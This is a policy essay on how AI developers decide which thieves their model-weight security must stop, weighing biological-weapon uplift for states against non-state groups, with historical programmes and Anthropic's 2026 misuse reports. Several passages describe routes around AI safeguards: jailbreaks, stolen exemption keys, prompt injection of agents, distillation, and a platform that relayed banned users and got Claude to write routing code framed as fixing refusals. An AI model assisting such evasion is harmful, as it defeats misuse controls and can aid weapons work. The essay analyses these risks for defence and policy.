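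Google's reason is that a model able to automate AI research could lead to all the other dangers. A thief could use it to build much more powerful systems, perhaps before anyone had found a way to defend against them. Google thinks this risk justifies "exceptional security" even if that slows its own work considerably, and says the whole industry would have to adopt the same level of security.

The thief in this scenario also needs a lot of computing power, which states and large companies are more likely than terrorists to have. Google expects people with few resources to gain most from stealing a model that can help with biological weapons. The best-resourced thieves could gain most from a model that can automate research, so by the same reasoning that model needs much stronger protection.

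Google makes a different argument in its entry on cyberattacks. It accepts that a model might interest "well-resourced state actors" but still recommends 2+, because it thinks defenders can adapt and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. The point about defenders applies less well to biology, since Google says that some CBRN threats are hard to defend against. Its lower level for biology therefore depends almost entirely on its judgement about who would gain and what they could steal.

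OpenAI requires the same security controls for models that reach its High threshold in biology, hacking or AI self-improvement. For self-improvement, those controls are the only specific requirement at High. A model reaches High in self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI acts at this point because large investments in security take time and need to be well advanced before a model can improve itself without people.

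### What the laws require

Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice must define a Security Goal, a term xAI also uses. The goal must reflect what the developer's models can do and cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. The Code doesn't set a RAND level. A developer that expects state attackers must include them, but it largely decides for itself whether to expect them.

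California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company protects unreleased weights from insiders or outsiders who might copy or alter them without permission. The law doesn't set a level of protection or specify which outsiders a company must be able to stop. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended in 2026 to follow California's law closely, also calls for a published approach without setting a level of protection.

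These rules all cover the most powerful general-purpose models, defined largely by the computing power used to train them. A covered developer has to address weight security even if its model couldn't help a novice make a biological weapon.

The companies' documents show how much freedom this leaves them. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California and the EU. It divides CBRN risk into three tiers, and the upper two repeat the wording of High and Critical almost exactly. But its measures for protecting weights, such as encryption, approval by several people and restricted outgoing traffic, apply regardless of tier. The framework discusses insiders but doesn't name any type of outside attacker. xAI drew on the same European code, and xAI (2025) said that an earlier version of its framework complied with the Californian law, but the current version names states as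 attackers.

The legal documents also cover smaller disasters than OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* does, but they don't set a higher standard for weight security. They include risks of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

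SB 53 may give companies a reason to be vague. A developer must follow the framework it publishes, so a promise to stop particular attackers creates a legal risk if its defences fall short. A general description of encryption and access controls is much easier to comply with.

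## Why should security depend on which thieves a model would help?

Anthropic and Google both decide how closely to guard a model partly by asking who would become more dangerous with a copy of it. For known biological weapons, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A model at the lower biological threshold mostly helps people who lack expertise.
2. States that want biological weapons already have experts.
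3. A state that stole the model would therefore be hardly more able to carry out a biological attack than before.
4. Stopping states costs far more than stopping everyone else.
5. So the developer should build security that stops the other thieves, and can leave protection against states for more capable models.

Anthropic gave a version of the first three steps in its 2025 policy. The point about cost appears there only as the general principle that safeguards should be proportional to a model's risks, with the strictest reserved for the most dangerous models. But the argument depends on that point, because a company that could keep out intelligence agencies cheaply would have no reason to accept even a tiny risk from them.

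Most of the argument's weaknesses come from its further assumption that whoever steals the model is the one who uses it.

### Why the number of possible attackers matters

Anthropic's stated worry is that a model at the lower threshold "could greatly increase the number of actors who could cause this sort of damage". The number of governments is limited, and if a few of them can already make a biological weapon, a model that slightly speeds up their scientists does not increase the number of possible attackers.

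A model that lets novices do the same work could greatly increase that number. Tens of millions of people have science degrees. If a model enabled one in ten thousand of them to build a weapon, thousands of people would gain that ability. Almost none of them would ever want to use it, but nobody could monitor them all as intelligence agencies monitor a handful of governments.

In its February 2026 report, Anthropic pointed out that individuals and small groups with modest resources sometimes attempt mass murder, and that they might kill many more people if they had biological weapons. Before today's AI models existed, the technologist Nathan Myhrvold (2013) warned that modern technology was giving small groups far more power to kill than ever before, perhaps as much as any state.

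Anthropic also saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities". It thinks robust defences against biological weapons are much harder to build than defences against hacking, and that an attack might come without early warning.

### The argument as a formula

The argument is easier to test when written as a sum. For each class of thief:

added risk = chance of theft × added chance of a successful attack × damage

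The middle term is the chance of an attack with the model minus the chance without it. For a state with a working weapons programme, this difference may be close to zero even if the state is very dangerous, because it was just as dangerous before the theft.

The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The table omits the damage because it is the same in every row.

| What happens | Chance of theft | Chance that the copy leaks | Added chance of a successful attack | Overall chance |
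|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-state thieves steal the model and use it | 5% | – | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| A state steals the model and uses it itself | 30% | – | 0.001% | 0.0003% |
| A state steals the model and its copy leaks to non-state groups | 30% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.003% |

The first two rows alone would seem to make a strong case for leaving out states. The state is six times as likely to steal the model, but its own use of it adds only about a seventeenth of the risk that non-state thieves add.

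Leakage adds ten times as much risk as the state's own use. Together, the two state rows total 0.0033 percent, about two-thirds of the figure for non-state thieves.

The 10 percent chance of a leak is a guess. If the other numbers stay fixed, leakage adds more risk than the state's own use whenever the chance of a leak is above 1 percent. At about 16 percent, theft by a state becomes as dangerous overall as theft by non-state groups. The case for ignoring states therefore depends much more on how well they would prevent a stolen model from leaking than on how good their biologists are.

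Improving a company's security also changes which thieves pose the greater risk. Suppose the 5 percent applies to a company with ordinary protection, and that ASL-3 lowers it to 1 percent but has no effect on the state. The risk from non-state thieves would fall from 0.005 to 0.001 percent, while the risk from the state would stay at 0.0033 percent, more than three times as large. Most of the company's remaining theft risk would then come from the state attackers that ASL-3 leaves out.

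That alone doesn't make protection against states the best next investment. In this example, ASL-3 removes 0.004 percentage points of risk. Halving the state's chance of theft would remove less than half as much and, judging by RAND's description of what the higher security levels involve, would probably cost much more.

The damage term hardly affects the comparison between thieves, but it determines whether the security is worth paying for. The blogger jefftk noted in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* that the deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. If an attack kills five people, the expected deaths in every row of the table are negligible. If it kills ten million, roughly the toll of COVID-19, the expected deaths are 500 for non-state thieves, 30 for the state's own use and 300 for leakage.

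jefftk argued that past attacks are a poor guide and that a small group might one day be able to kill everyone. Anthropic takes a similar view of the sums, if not of the extreme case: it thinks the possible damage is large enough to make the expected harm substantial even if few people ever try.

The damage might also differ between attackers. If a state's attack would do ten times as much harm as a terrorist group's, the state's own use would matter as much as leakage.

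### Do states really gain so little?

States differ widely in expertise. A government with no weapons scientists could be in much the same position as a novice group, but with laboratories, money and no police to hide from. If the model raised such a state's chance of a successful attack by 0.1 percent, as it does for non-state groups in the example, and the state still had a 30 percent chance of stealing the model, the state's own use would add 0.03 percent to the risk of an attack, six times the figure for non-state thieves.

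A state that short of scientists may also be short of good hackers. If it had only a 1 percent chance of stealing the model, its contribution would drop to 0.001 percent. The dangerous states are those that are strong in hacking but weak in biology, or that can get a copy from a more capable ally. A rule that treats "states" as a single class doesn't distinguish them from other states.

Experts can also benefit from a model that only tells them things they could have worked out themselves. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), on people who had misused Claude, measured uplift by speed, scale and depth. By that measure, a weapons programme could benefit from finishing sooner or exploring more options at once, even if its scientists already knew how to do every step. Anthropic's concern about the number of attackers doesn't cover this benefit.

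The claim that well-resourced groups gain little has become harder to defend as models have improved. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel weapons. Later that year, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, with its safeguards removed, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although it still placed the model below the higher biological threshold. A well-resourced group isn't necessarily a state, but the later assessment still casts doubt on Anthropic's 2025 prediction that states would gain nothing meaningful.

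Deterrence gives the argument some support that doesn't depend on expertise. A government could lose its territory, its economy and its hold on power if others traced an attack back to it. A pandemic might also spread to its own people. Someone who expects to die in the attack, or who wants society to collapse, has much less to lose. So even if a model greatly increased a state's ability to attack, the state might hesitate to use it, which keeps the added chance of an attack low.

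This reasoning applies best to an open, deliberate attack. Deterrence is weaker if a government thinks it could hide its role, and it does not prevent an accident at a weapons laboratory or stop a stolen model from leaking.

### The thief need not be the user

The people most able to steal a model are often not the ones most likely to use it for a biological attack, even among non-state thieves. A ransomware gang that stole Claude would probably try to extort Anthropic or sell the copy, and any biological danger would come mostly from whoever ended up with it. Google makes part of this point when it argues that the people who would gain most from a model are unlikely to manage a theft at the level of a crime syndicate.

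The case for ASL-3 itself relies heavily on the risk that thieves will pass stolen copies to others. Without that risk, the only non-state thieves to worry about at the biological threshold would be people who wanted to carry out an attack and were also very good hackers, and there can't be many of those. A company that guards against gangs because they might sell a model also has to consider what a state might do with one.

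A state's stolen copy of the weights could spread in several ways. The state might give it to an armed group that it already supplies with money and weapons. It might publish the weights to hurt the company it stole them from, or to give its own firms a free model to build on. Or it might secure them poorly. To use the model, the state would put it on servers where its engineers could work with it, perhaps at several agencies and contractors. Each would have its own staff and weak points, and none would have Anthropic's reasons for keeping the model from terrorists.

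Most of these points have good replies. A state that spent millions of dollars stealing a model would want to keep the advantage to itself. Publishing the weights would give them to its rivals and might expose the theft. Governments that sponsor armed groups usually want some control over what those groups do, and a contagious disease is about the hardest weapon to control. A leak would also add less danger if models that anyone can download had already reached the same level.

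These replies address deliberate sharing but are much less useful against carelessness, because a state can lose its copy without anyone deciding to share it. There is no good evidence on how often that would happen with model weights, so the 10 percent in the example could easily be several times too high or too low.

Anthropic's current policy has a test that could cover such a leak. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic recommends that developers of models at the lower threshold make a strong case that neither use of their products nor "theft of model weights" will make "individual users and relatively small teams" significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this test itself but doesn't guarantee it.

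The test specifies who must not benefit from stolen weights, whether or not they stole the weights themselves. Taken literally, it covers a small team that uses a copy a state stole and then lost. But Anthropic suggests meeting it with only "precautions against opportunistic theft", which would do little to stop a state. Either Anthropic considers such leaks too unlikely to matter, or it wrote the test without them in mind.

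### Anthropic's reasons for thinking wide release unlikely

Anthropic's February 2026 report suggests that the company had at least considered leaks. It listed eight ways someone might get lasting help with a weapon from one of its models, and two of them began with stolen weights. In one, the attacker steals the weights and uses the copy privately. In the other, a thief makes a version without safeguards "relatively widely available", and somebody else uses it to work on a weapon.

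Anthropic thought the second of these unlikely because the weights are hard to steal, and the thief would then have to keep the model generally available without Anthropic finding out and getting it shut down. Anthropic redacted some of the detail, so it may have other reasons.

Theft is difficult, which is a good reason to worry less about criminals. It isn't a good reason to worry less about states, because ASL-3 isn't built to stop them. States are the thieves most likely to succeed, and in their case the argument depends almost entirely on shutting down the stolen copy.

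Anthropic might be able to shut down a website that offered a stolen model to the public. Running a large model at that scale takes racks of expensive chips, and Anthropic could find any service that strangers can find. It could then complain to the hosting company or the police, but would have much less success if the servers were in the country that had carried out the theft. If the thief posted the weights for download, Anthropic would have to track down every copy, including those already on private machines.

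If a state gave its copy to one group instead of making the model widely available, the transfer would be even harder to notice, and Anthropic might never hear of it. This case falls between the report's two theft scenarios. Another of the eight scenarios, which Anthropic redacted completely, may cover it.

Suppose Anthropic's reasoning justifies lowering the estimated chance of a leak from 10 percent to 1 percent. In the example, leakage would then add 0.0003 percent, the same as the state's own use, and states' total contribution would be about an eighth of that from non-state thieves at a company with ordinary security. Leaving states out would then be easy to defend. But an estimate that low needs evidence about how well states protect stolen software, and Anthropic's published reasons are about what Anthropic itself would notice.

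### Easier ways to reach an unguarded model

Someone who wants Claude's help with a weapon doesn't have to steal anything. Anthropic assumed that a non-expert would need to ask dozens of questions over weeks or months, so it looked for routes that would give reliable access for that long. The February report compares them:

| Route | Anthropic's view in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Use a universal jailbreak that anyone can find online | The most likely route if safeguards were absent; the company knew of no such jailbreak since May 2025 |
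| Discover a universal jailbreak and keep it secret | Plausible, but most jailbreaks seem to make the model's answers worse |
| Buy a secret jailbreak on the black market | Unlikely, since every buyer would have to keep it from Anthropic |
| Misuse an exemption granted to a trusted customer | Unlikely, though not implausible |
| Steal the weights for private use | Very challenging for most attackers |
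| Use a stolen model that someone else has released | Unlikely |
| Ask harmless-looking questions and piece the answers together | Unlikely, because the classifiers are designed to limit this |

Some of these routes are open to many people. One large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 users exempt from the biology classifiers, and a few hundred other people also had exemptions. Anthropic also offers an unguarded version to US government users with security clearances. Millions of people hold such clearances, but the version can be reached only through isolated government networks. An attacker who stole an exempt user's access key would get much of what a stolen model offers, at least until Anthropic noticed.

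According to the security blogger's commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic's report also considers an attacker who hides instructions in a web page, hoping an exempt customer's AI agent will read and obey them. Anthropic thinks this is extremely unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, because if people could hijack agents reliably, somebody would already be doing it on a large scale to get free computing.

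The other possibility is distillation, in which someone collects many of Claude's answers and uses them to train a different model. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology. The attacker would control the resulting model and could use it without Anthropic's classifiers. In Anthropic's tests, its defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed.

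Trained people also look for help through ordinary accounts. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). They could use the model without stealing it, but because it ran on Anthropic's servers, the company had a chance to catch them.

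### The eleven months without biology filters

In the largest known gap, which none of these lists included, outside contractors used Claude without the biology classifiers for the eleven months to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges, roughly 2,700 each. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model.

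Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic admitted that many vendors couldn't have screened out even the low-skilled attackers covered by its lower biological threshold. It thought someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of these vendors, and a job testing the model's defences would have been enough.

Anthropic then checked whether anyone had taken advantage. It had no log of this, so it had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message that people had sent in the period. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the model's defences. Staff read the 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clear misuse.

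That is fairly reassuring, but would be more so if the search hadn't relied on one AI model to pick out the worrying messages. Anthropic was also reassured that most of the conversations were short, but a patient person could spread a long project over many short conversations.

The gap supports part of the case for leaving state attackers out of the security target. Someone with a science degree and no hacking skills could get hired by a data-labelling firm far more easily than they could copy terabytes out of a guarded network. A company with a limited budget can probably reduce the biological risk more cheaply by checking where its filters are switched off than by defending against intelligence agencies.

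It also gives a reason to distrust small probabilities. When Anthropic rated this risk "very low but not negligible" in February, the gap was still open, and the company later acknowledged that it had not considered the contractor platforms. As The Next Web reported, Anthropic has since revised the rating to "low" and said that other, similar problems are now more likely to exist. Anthropic's judgement that a stolen model is unlikely to spread comes from the same February report. Nothing suggests that this judgement is wrong, but the people who made it had overlooked an easier route.

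A company also has to consider the routes together, because the formula counts only what a stolen copy adds to what people can already get. While the filters were off, a contractor who wanted help with a weapon would have gained almost nothing from a leaked copy of the same model. Once Anthropic switched them on, a leaked copy became more useful to that person. Each gap that Anthropic closes in its own services makes a leak from a state, which Anthropic can't undo, more dangerous by comparison.

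## What do state and non-state weapons programmes show about who would gain from AI?

Anthropic leaves state attackers out of its security standard on the assumption that governments seeking biological weapons already have people who can make them. Five past programmes provide a rough test of this assumption. The governments of the Soviet Union, Iraq and South Africa each ran one, as did the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda.

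### Five programmes compared

All five programmes were secret, so the figures are approximate. Most of what outsiders know comes from defectors, weapons inspectors, captured documents and trials.

| Programme | Duration | Staff | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1920s to 1992, largest from the 1970s | Tens of thousands | Probably billions of dollars | Many kinds of weapon, and factories to make them in bulk |
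| Iraq | A brief attempt in the 1970s, then 1985 to 1991 | Probably a few hundred at most | Far less than its nuclear programme | Filled bombs and missile warheads, which it never used |
| South Africa | 1981 to the mid-1990s | About 200, including chemical work | About $10 million a year | Poisons for killing individuals, but no weapon for mass killing |
| Aum Shinrikyo | About 1990 to 1995 | Perhaps a dozen on biology | A share of the cult's large fortune | Several biological attacks with no known casualties |
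| al-Qaeda | About 1999 to 2001 | A handful | Very little | No weapon |

The Soviet programme most strongly supports the idea that states need no help. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, in 1975, but secretly kept expanding its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, notes that most of Biopreparat's thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive science. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, who defected to the United States in 1992, described colleagues who learned the real purpose only when promoted into an inner circle.

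That secrecy made it hard for scientists at one institute to learn from those at another. The programme still produced weapons. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk accidentally released some of what the programme had made, killing at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

Iraq's programme had far fewer people. It restarted in 1985 and had filled bombs and missile warheads by the Gulf War in early 1991. Rihab Taha, who ran much of the research, had a doctorate from a British university, and Iraq bought much of its equipment abroad. But its scientists had little experience of weapons work, their leaders did not welcome bad news, and they had to rush as war approached. Outside experts later judged the weapons crude and likely to perform poorly.

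South Africa's programme, Project Coast, had narrower aims. A military doctor named Wouter Basson ran it with little supervision. In 1998, witnesses told the country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission that it had made poisons for killing opponents of apartheid. Project Coast never produced a biological weapon for mass killing, but it is unclear how hard its staff tried to make one, so its record is weak evidence about what the state could have done.

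Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a mass scale, and it had money, land and members with scientific training. The head of its biological weapons work had studied biology at graduate level. The cult carried out several biological attacks in and around Tokyo, none of which is known to have harmed anyone, and in at least one case the material it released was harmless. It chose people for their loyalty, rushed from one project to the next, and had no one with experience of making such weapons. Its chemists, however, made a nerve agent that killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 and injured thousands.

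al-Qaeda recruited a Pakistani microbiologist and a Malaysian with an American biology degree, and began to set up a laboratory in Afghanistan. The American-led invasion in late 2001 put an end to the project before it had produced a weapon. Since the work had only just started, it is hard to say whether they would have succeeded.

Iraq and Aum both had scientists with advanced degrees but little experience of weapons, and both spent about five years trying to make them. Only Iraq succeeded, and its weapons were poor. As a state, it could order equipment openly, assign staff full time and run a site for years without fear of the police, advantages that a language model doesn't provide.

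Five programmes are too few to settle much, and the sample is skewed because it excludes undiscovered programmes. Still, they show how much states differ in their need for outside advice. The Soviet Union needed little by the 1980s, while Iraq would probably have found it very useful.

### The expert behind the anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of 2001 are hard to classify as the work of either a state or a non-state programme. The letters, sent to American news organisations and two senators, killed five people and made 17 others ill.

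The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins had acted alone. Ivins was a microbiologist who had spent decades working on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. In 2011 a panel of the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from, although the FBI had also relied on other evidence.

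If the FBI was right, the attacker was a non-state actor with a state's training, materials and laboratory. The government had trained him to protect people from the disease. He did not need an AI model, and a rule aimed at novices would not have addressed attackers like him.

The case supports the view that expertise is the main obstacle, since one trained person with the right access did more harm than Aum's whole biological team. It also weakens the assumption that a state's expertise stays under the state's control. If a government stole a model and gave it to its weapons scientists, each would have the training and an unguarded copy. Deterrence might stop their government from using a weapon but would do much less to stop one disturbed or angry employee.

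### Why well-funded programmes have struggled

One reading of this history is that states already have expertise and everyone else lacks it, which fits Anthropic's 2025 exclusion. The Soviet Union could train thousands of specialists, while al-Qaeda had to rely on a few recruits.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that developing biological weapons was slow, difficult and expensive, and that the results rarely matched expectations however much a government spent. She examined the American and Soviet programmes and several smaller ones, interviewing former weapons scientists from both countries and studying archives on other state and terrorist programmes. Her chapter titles describe the American programme as "scientific progress, operational failure" and the Soviet one as "failed integration".

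Her explanation starts with the weapons' dependence on living organisms. These are sensitive to handling and behave unpredictably, so specialised knowledge matters more than it would for a machine. Much of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can't fully write it down and instead acquire it through practice and by working alongside someone who already has it. For example, someone with only a bread recipe may fail several times before learning to feel when the dough is ready.

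Tacit knowledge is held by people and teams, so management affects whether a programme keeps it. A programme can lose it when an experienced scientist leaves, or fail to spread it because secrecy keeps teams apart. In a 2012 article, also called *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that even a programme with the right information and expertise is not guaranteed to succeed. This challenges Anthropic's premise that having trained people is nearly the same as being able to make a weapon.

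Her argument has limits, since the Soviet Union did produce weapons in bulk. Amesh Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, agreed that poor management had caused trouble for even the most capable programmes. But he pointed out that she claimed only that large-scale production was more likely in some settings than in others, not that it was impossible.

Whether a programme failed also depends on what it was trying to do. Generals want a weapon that can be stored for years and has a predictable effect on a chosen target. A programme could fall well short of that and still make something capable of starting a pandemic, which is the outcome Anthropic worries about most. The Soviet programme's organisational failures are therefore only partly reassuring.

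### What a model can and can't supply

According to George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks AI does not remove the expertise barrier, because new tools create new problems that take new expertise to solve. Her work therefore doesn't imply that AI would rescue a struggling state programme. If she is right, a model would help both state and non-state actors less than AI companies fear.

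But if a model does remove part of the barrier, the group that gains most may be one that has everything else. Suppose that a working weapon requires enough knowledge, enough hands-on skill and a competent organisation, and that each group has some independent chance of having each. Suppose also that a model raises the chance of having enough knowledge to 90 percent and changes nothing else. The numbers are invented:

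| Group | Knowledge | Hands-on skill | Organisation | Chance of success without the model | With it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice group | 10% | 5% | 20% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.8 |
| State with a weak programme | 50% | 40% | 50% | 10% | 18% | 8 |
| State with an established programme | 90% | 80% | 75% | 54% | 54% | 0 |

The weak state's chance of success rises by ten times as many percentage points as the novices' chance, and the added risk of an attack depends on that rise. The state already has laboratories and staff who can use good advice. The novices become nine times as likely to succeed, while the state's chance less than doubles, but the novices still fail nearly every time because they lack skill and organisation.

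The number of groups matters too. If ten novice groups made an attempt for every weak state that did, novices and weak states would add equally to the number of new weapons. Novices might also be more willing to use a weapon than a government that fears retaliation. So Anthropic could still be right to worry more about novices, but it couldn't justify this by saying that states have nothing to gain, because in this example that is true only of the state with an established programme.

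Novices would gain much more if a model could also teach practical skill. If it raised their chance of having enough skill from 5 to 20 percent, their overall chance of success would be 3.6 percent and their gain would be 3.5 percentage points, more than four times as large as before. The weak state would benefit less from this teaching because its staff can already learn from one another.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) challenged the idea that the need for tacit knowledge protects against this risk. They warned that safety assessments based on that idea may give a false sense of security. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist, evidently Anders Breivik, who taught himself the complex chemistry needed to build the bomb that killed eight people in Oslo in 2011. They also discussed earlier attempts to document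 the steps in difficult work with viruses, which suggests that some of the knowledge experts call tacit just hasn't been written down.

The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can learn more from written instructions than experts might expect, but it is weaker evidence about biology. Aum's chemists killed people, while its biologists, with the same money and leader, did not. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about living organisms would help explain the difference.

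A model might also help with organisation, which would favour states. Scientists in secret programmes can't consult colleagues outside their own small group, and this hampers their work. A model running on a closed network could answer questions from many fields without anybody having to bring in another person. It wouldn't replace a skilled technician or a good manager, but it could make secrecy less of a hindrance. Nobody has tested this on a real weapons programme. A stolen copy would suit secret work much better than an account on a company's servers, because the company could not read the questions.

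### Which states might have programmes now?

The U.S. State Department (2025) publishes a yearly assessment of whether countries are keeping their arms-control agreements. Its April 2025 edition covers 2024, when 186 parties belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention. It raised concerns about four of them, with different degrees of certainty:

| Country | The department's conclusion | What it said about ability |
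|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme and is violating the treaty | Highly capable, and able to produce and use weapons for a range of military aims |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and is violating the treaty | Able to produce agents for military purposes and to do genetic engineering |
| Iran | Has not given up its intention to do offensive research | Could turn civilian and defensive research to making weapons if its leaders asked |
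| China | Has done work with possible weapons uses, which raises concerns about compliance | Probably able to use public AI tools to advance work relevant to weapons |

Russia fits the assumption that states already have expertise. The department thinks Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and noted continuing renovations at a military institute that once worked on turning viruses into weapons. Russian specialists would gain little from a model at the lower biological threshold, but might gain more from a stronger one that could help them design something new.

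China is the only one of the four for which the department mentioned AI. The department said that China probably couldn't make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation but could probably use publicly available AI tools. It assessed that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. It did not conclude that China has one today, and said it lacked the information to tell whether China had ever eliminated the earlier programme.

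Theft by a state would be most worrying if that state were strong in hacking but weaker in biology, and North Korea may come closest to that combination. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. The State Department said that North Korea was still improving its biological abilities by buying equipment from abroad and working with other countries on dual-use science, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. The department credited it with real ability, but relied partly on reports from North Korea's own academy of sciences, which has reason to exaggerate.

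Iran is harder to classify. The department found it difficult to separate Iran's legitimate public health and defensive work from work the treaty would prohibit. It also didn't know whether Iran's leaders had ordered scientists to keep a weapons option open. A country in that position has trained people and equipment but perhaps no dedicated programme, and a model might shorten the time between deciding to build a weapon and having one.

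These are one government's judgements, and the published version includes little of the evidence behind them. American intelligence has at times badly underestimated or overestimated secret biological programmes. Western governments grasped the scale of the Soviet programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. In 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had an active programme, but inspectors found after the 2003 invasion that it did not.

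Even so, if the assessment is roughly right, two governments have offensive programmes, and at least one is still trying to improve its own. Governments usually keep looking for better tools even when they are already good at something.

### The biological cases in Anthropic's 2026 threat report

Anthropic has some direct evidence of this interest. Its September 2026 report described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic believed no private company had previously published such evidence about its own platform. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries involved.

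| Work | Apparent setting | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application to alter a mosquito-borne virus | Civilian researchers, with the work planned at a military institute | The classifier blocked the original requests; Claude later helped to edit research documents |
| Planning experiments on bird flu | A researcher with a credible institution behind them | Helped over several weeks, but only through Anthropic's weakest class of model |
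| A grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus | A state-associated infectious disease laboratory | Drafted the whole application in about an hour |
| A computer-based study of venoms | A state-supported research programme | Helped, largely without being blocked |
| Computer-based redesign of toxins | A national public research programme | Helped, largely without being blocked |

In the mosquito-borne virus case, Anthropic traced the request to an online platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with civilian or military ties. The platform sent their questions through US servers to get around Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries, and it used a service that kept no record of the conversations. When Claude was likely to refuse a request, the platform passed it to a competitor's model.

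Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developers then changed their software to route biology questions to more permissive models. They got Claude to write much of the code by presenting it as a fix for needless refusals. The virus research also went ahead, and Claude gave editorial help with its results.

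The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic said its classifiers had kept this work off its stronger models, and estimated that the weaker ones had provided mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. That may be reassuring about the classifiers, but a scientist with an apparently serious research programme still found Sonnet 4 worth using for weeks, and Anthropic had left that model at the weaker ASL-2 standard in 2025.

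In the other three cases, the classifiers mostly let the work through. Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from learning how to make known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, but these users were trained people whose research could also lead to medicines. The smallpox-related proposal, for example, aimed to make a virus less harmful, but the same findings might help someone make one more harmful. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its strongest biological abilities only through programmes for vetted users.

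The report also adds to the doubts about Anthropic's 2025 prediction that states would gain little. Anthropic said tests clearly showed that its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, were well short of being able to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it could no longer give that assurance about its current models.

### How strong is the link to weapons?

Anthropic described the people in these cases as working scientists and did not assert that any of them intended harm. It took the cases as evidence that "state actors of concern" routinely evade its access controls to do dual-use research, and said they were not evidence of an imminent threat.

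The evidence for the scientists' affiliations seems fairly good, because some of it came from grant applications and progress reports that they showed Claude. The evidence that they were working on weapons is much weaker. Governments everywhere fund most basic biology, so "state-supported" could describe almost any university laboratory. The planned use of a military institute in the mosquito-borne virus case is more suspicious, but armies also study infectious diseases to protect their troops.

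Some of the behaviour is hard to explain innocently, such as the toxin researcher telling Claude to keep the identity of the materials vague in quarterly reports. But evading Anthropic's regional ban doesn't in itself suggest a weapons programme, because any scientist in a blocked country must do it to use Claude.

Scientists in a weapons programme might not know what their work is for. Anthropic compared this to Biopreparat, most of whose staff never learned its purpose. If a modern programme worked the same way, even a full record of one researcher's conversations might look like ordinary science.

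Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes, was one of two outside experts who read the report before publication and spoke to the *New York Times*. He went further than Anthropic, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" drawing on advanced AI (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). He also said that Russia, China and North Korea were all continuing to develop prohibited biological weapons, and argued that only trusted researchers should have access to models this capable.

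Neither Anthropic nor the State Department has publicly supported everything Weber said, though he may know things they have not published. Anthropic did not call the scientists weapons developers, and the department, in its published finding on China, did not conclude that the country has a current offensive programme. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Volz that the company didn't know whether the virus research was meant for a weapon, though he found the involvement of a military institution concerning.

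Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, saw real-world support for the fear that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens. She added that they could hide behind legitimate-looking research. Some newspapers left out the uncertainty. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the company's models to develop such weapons, which Anthropic never claimed.

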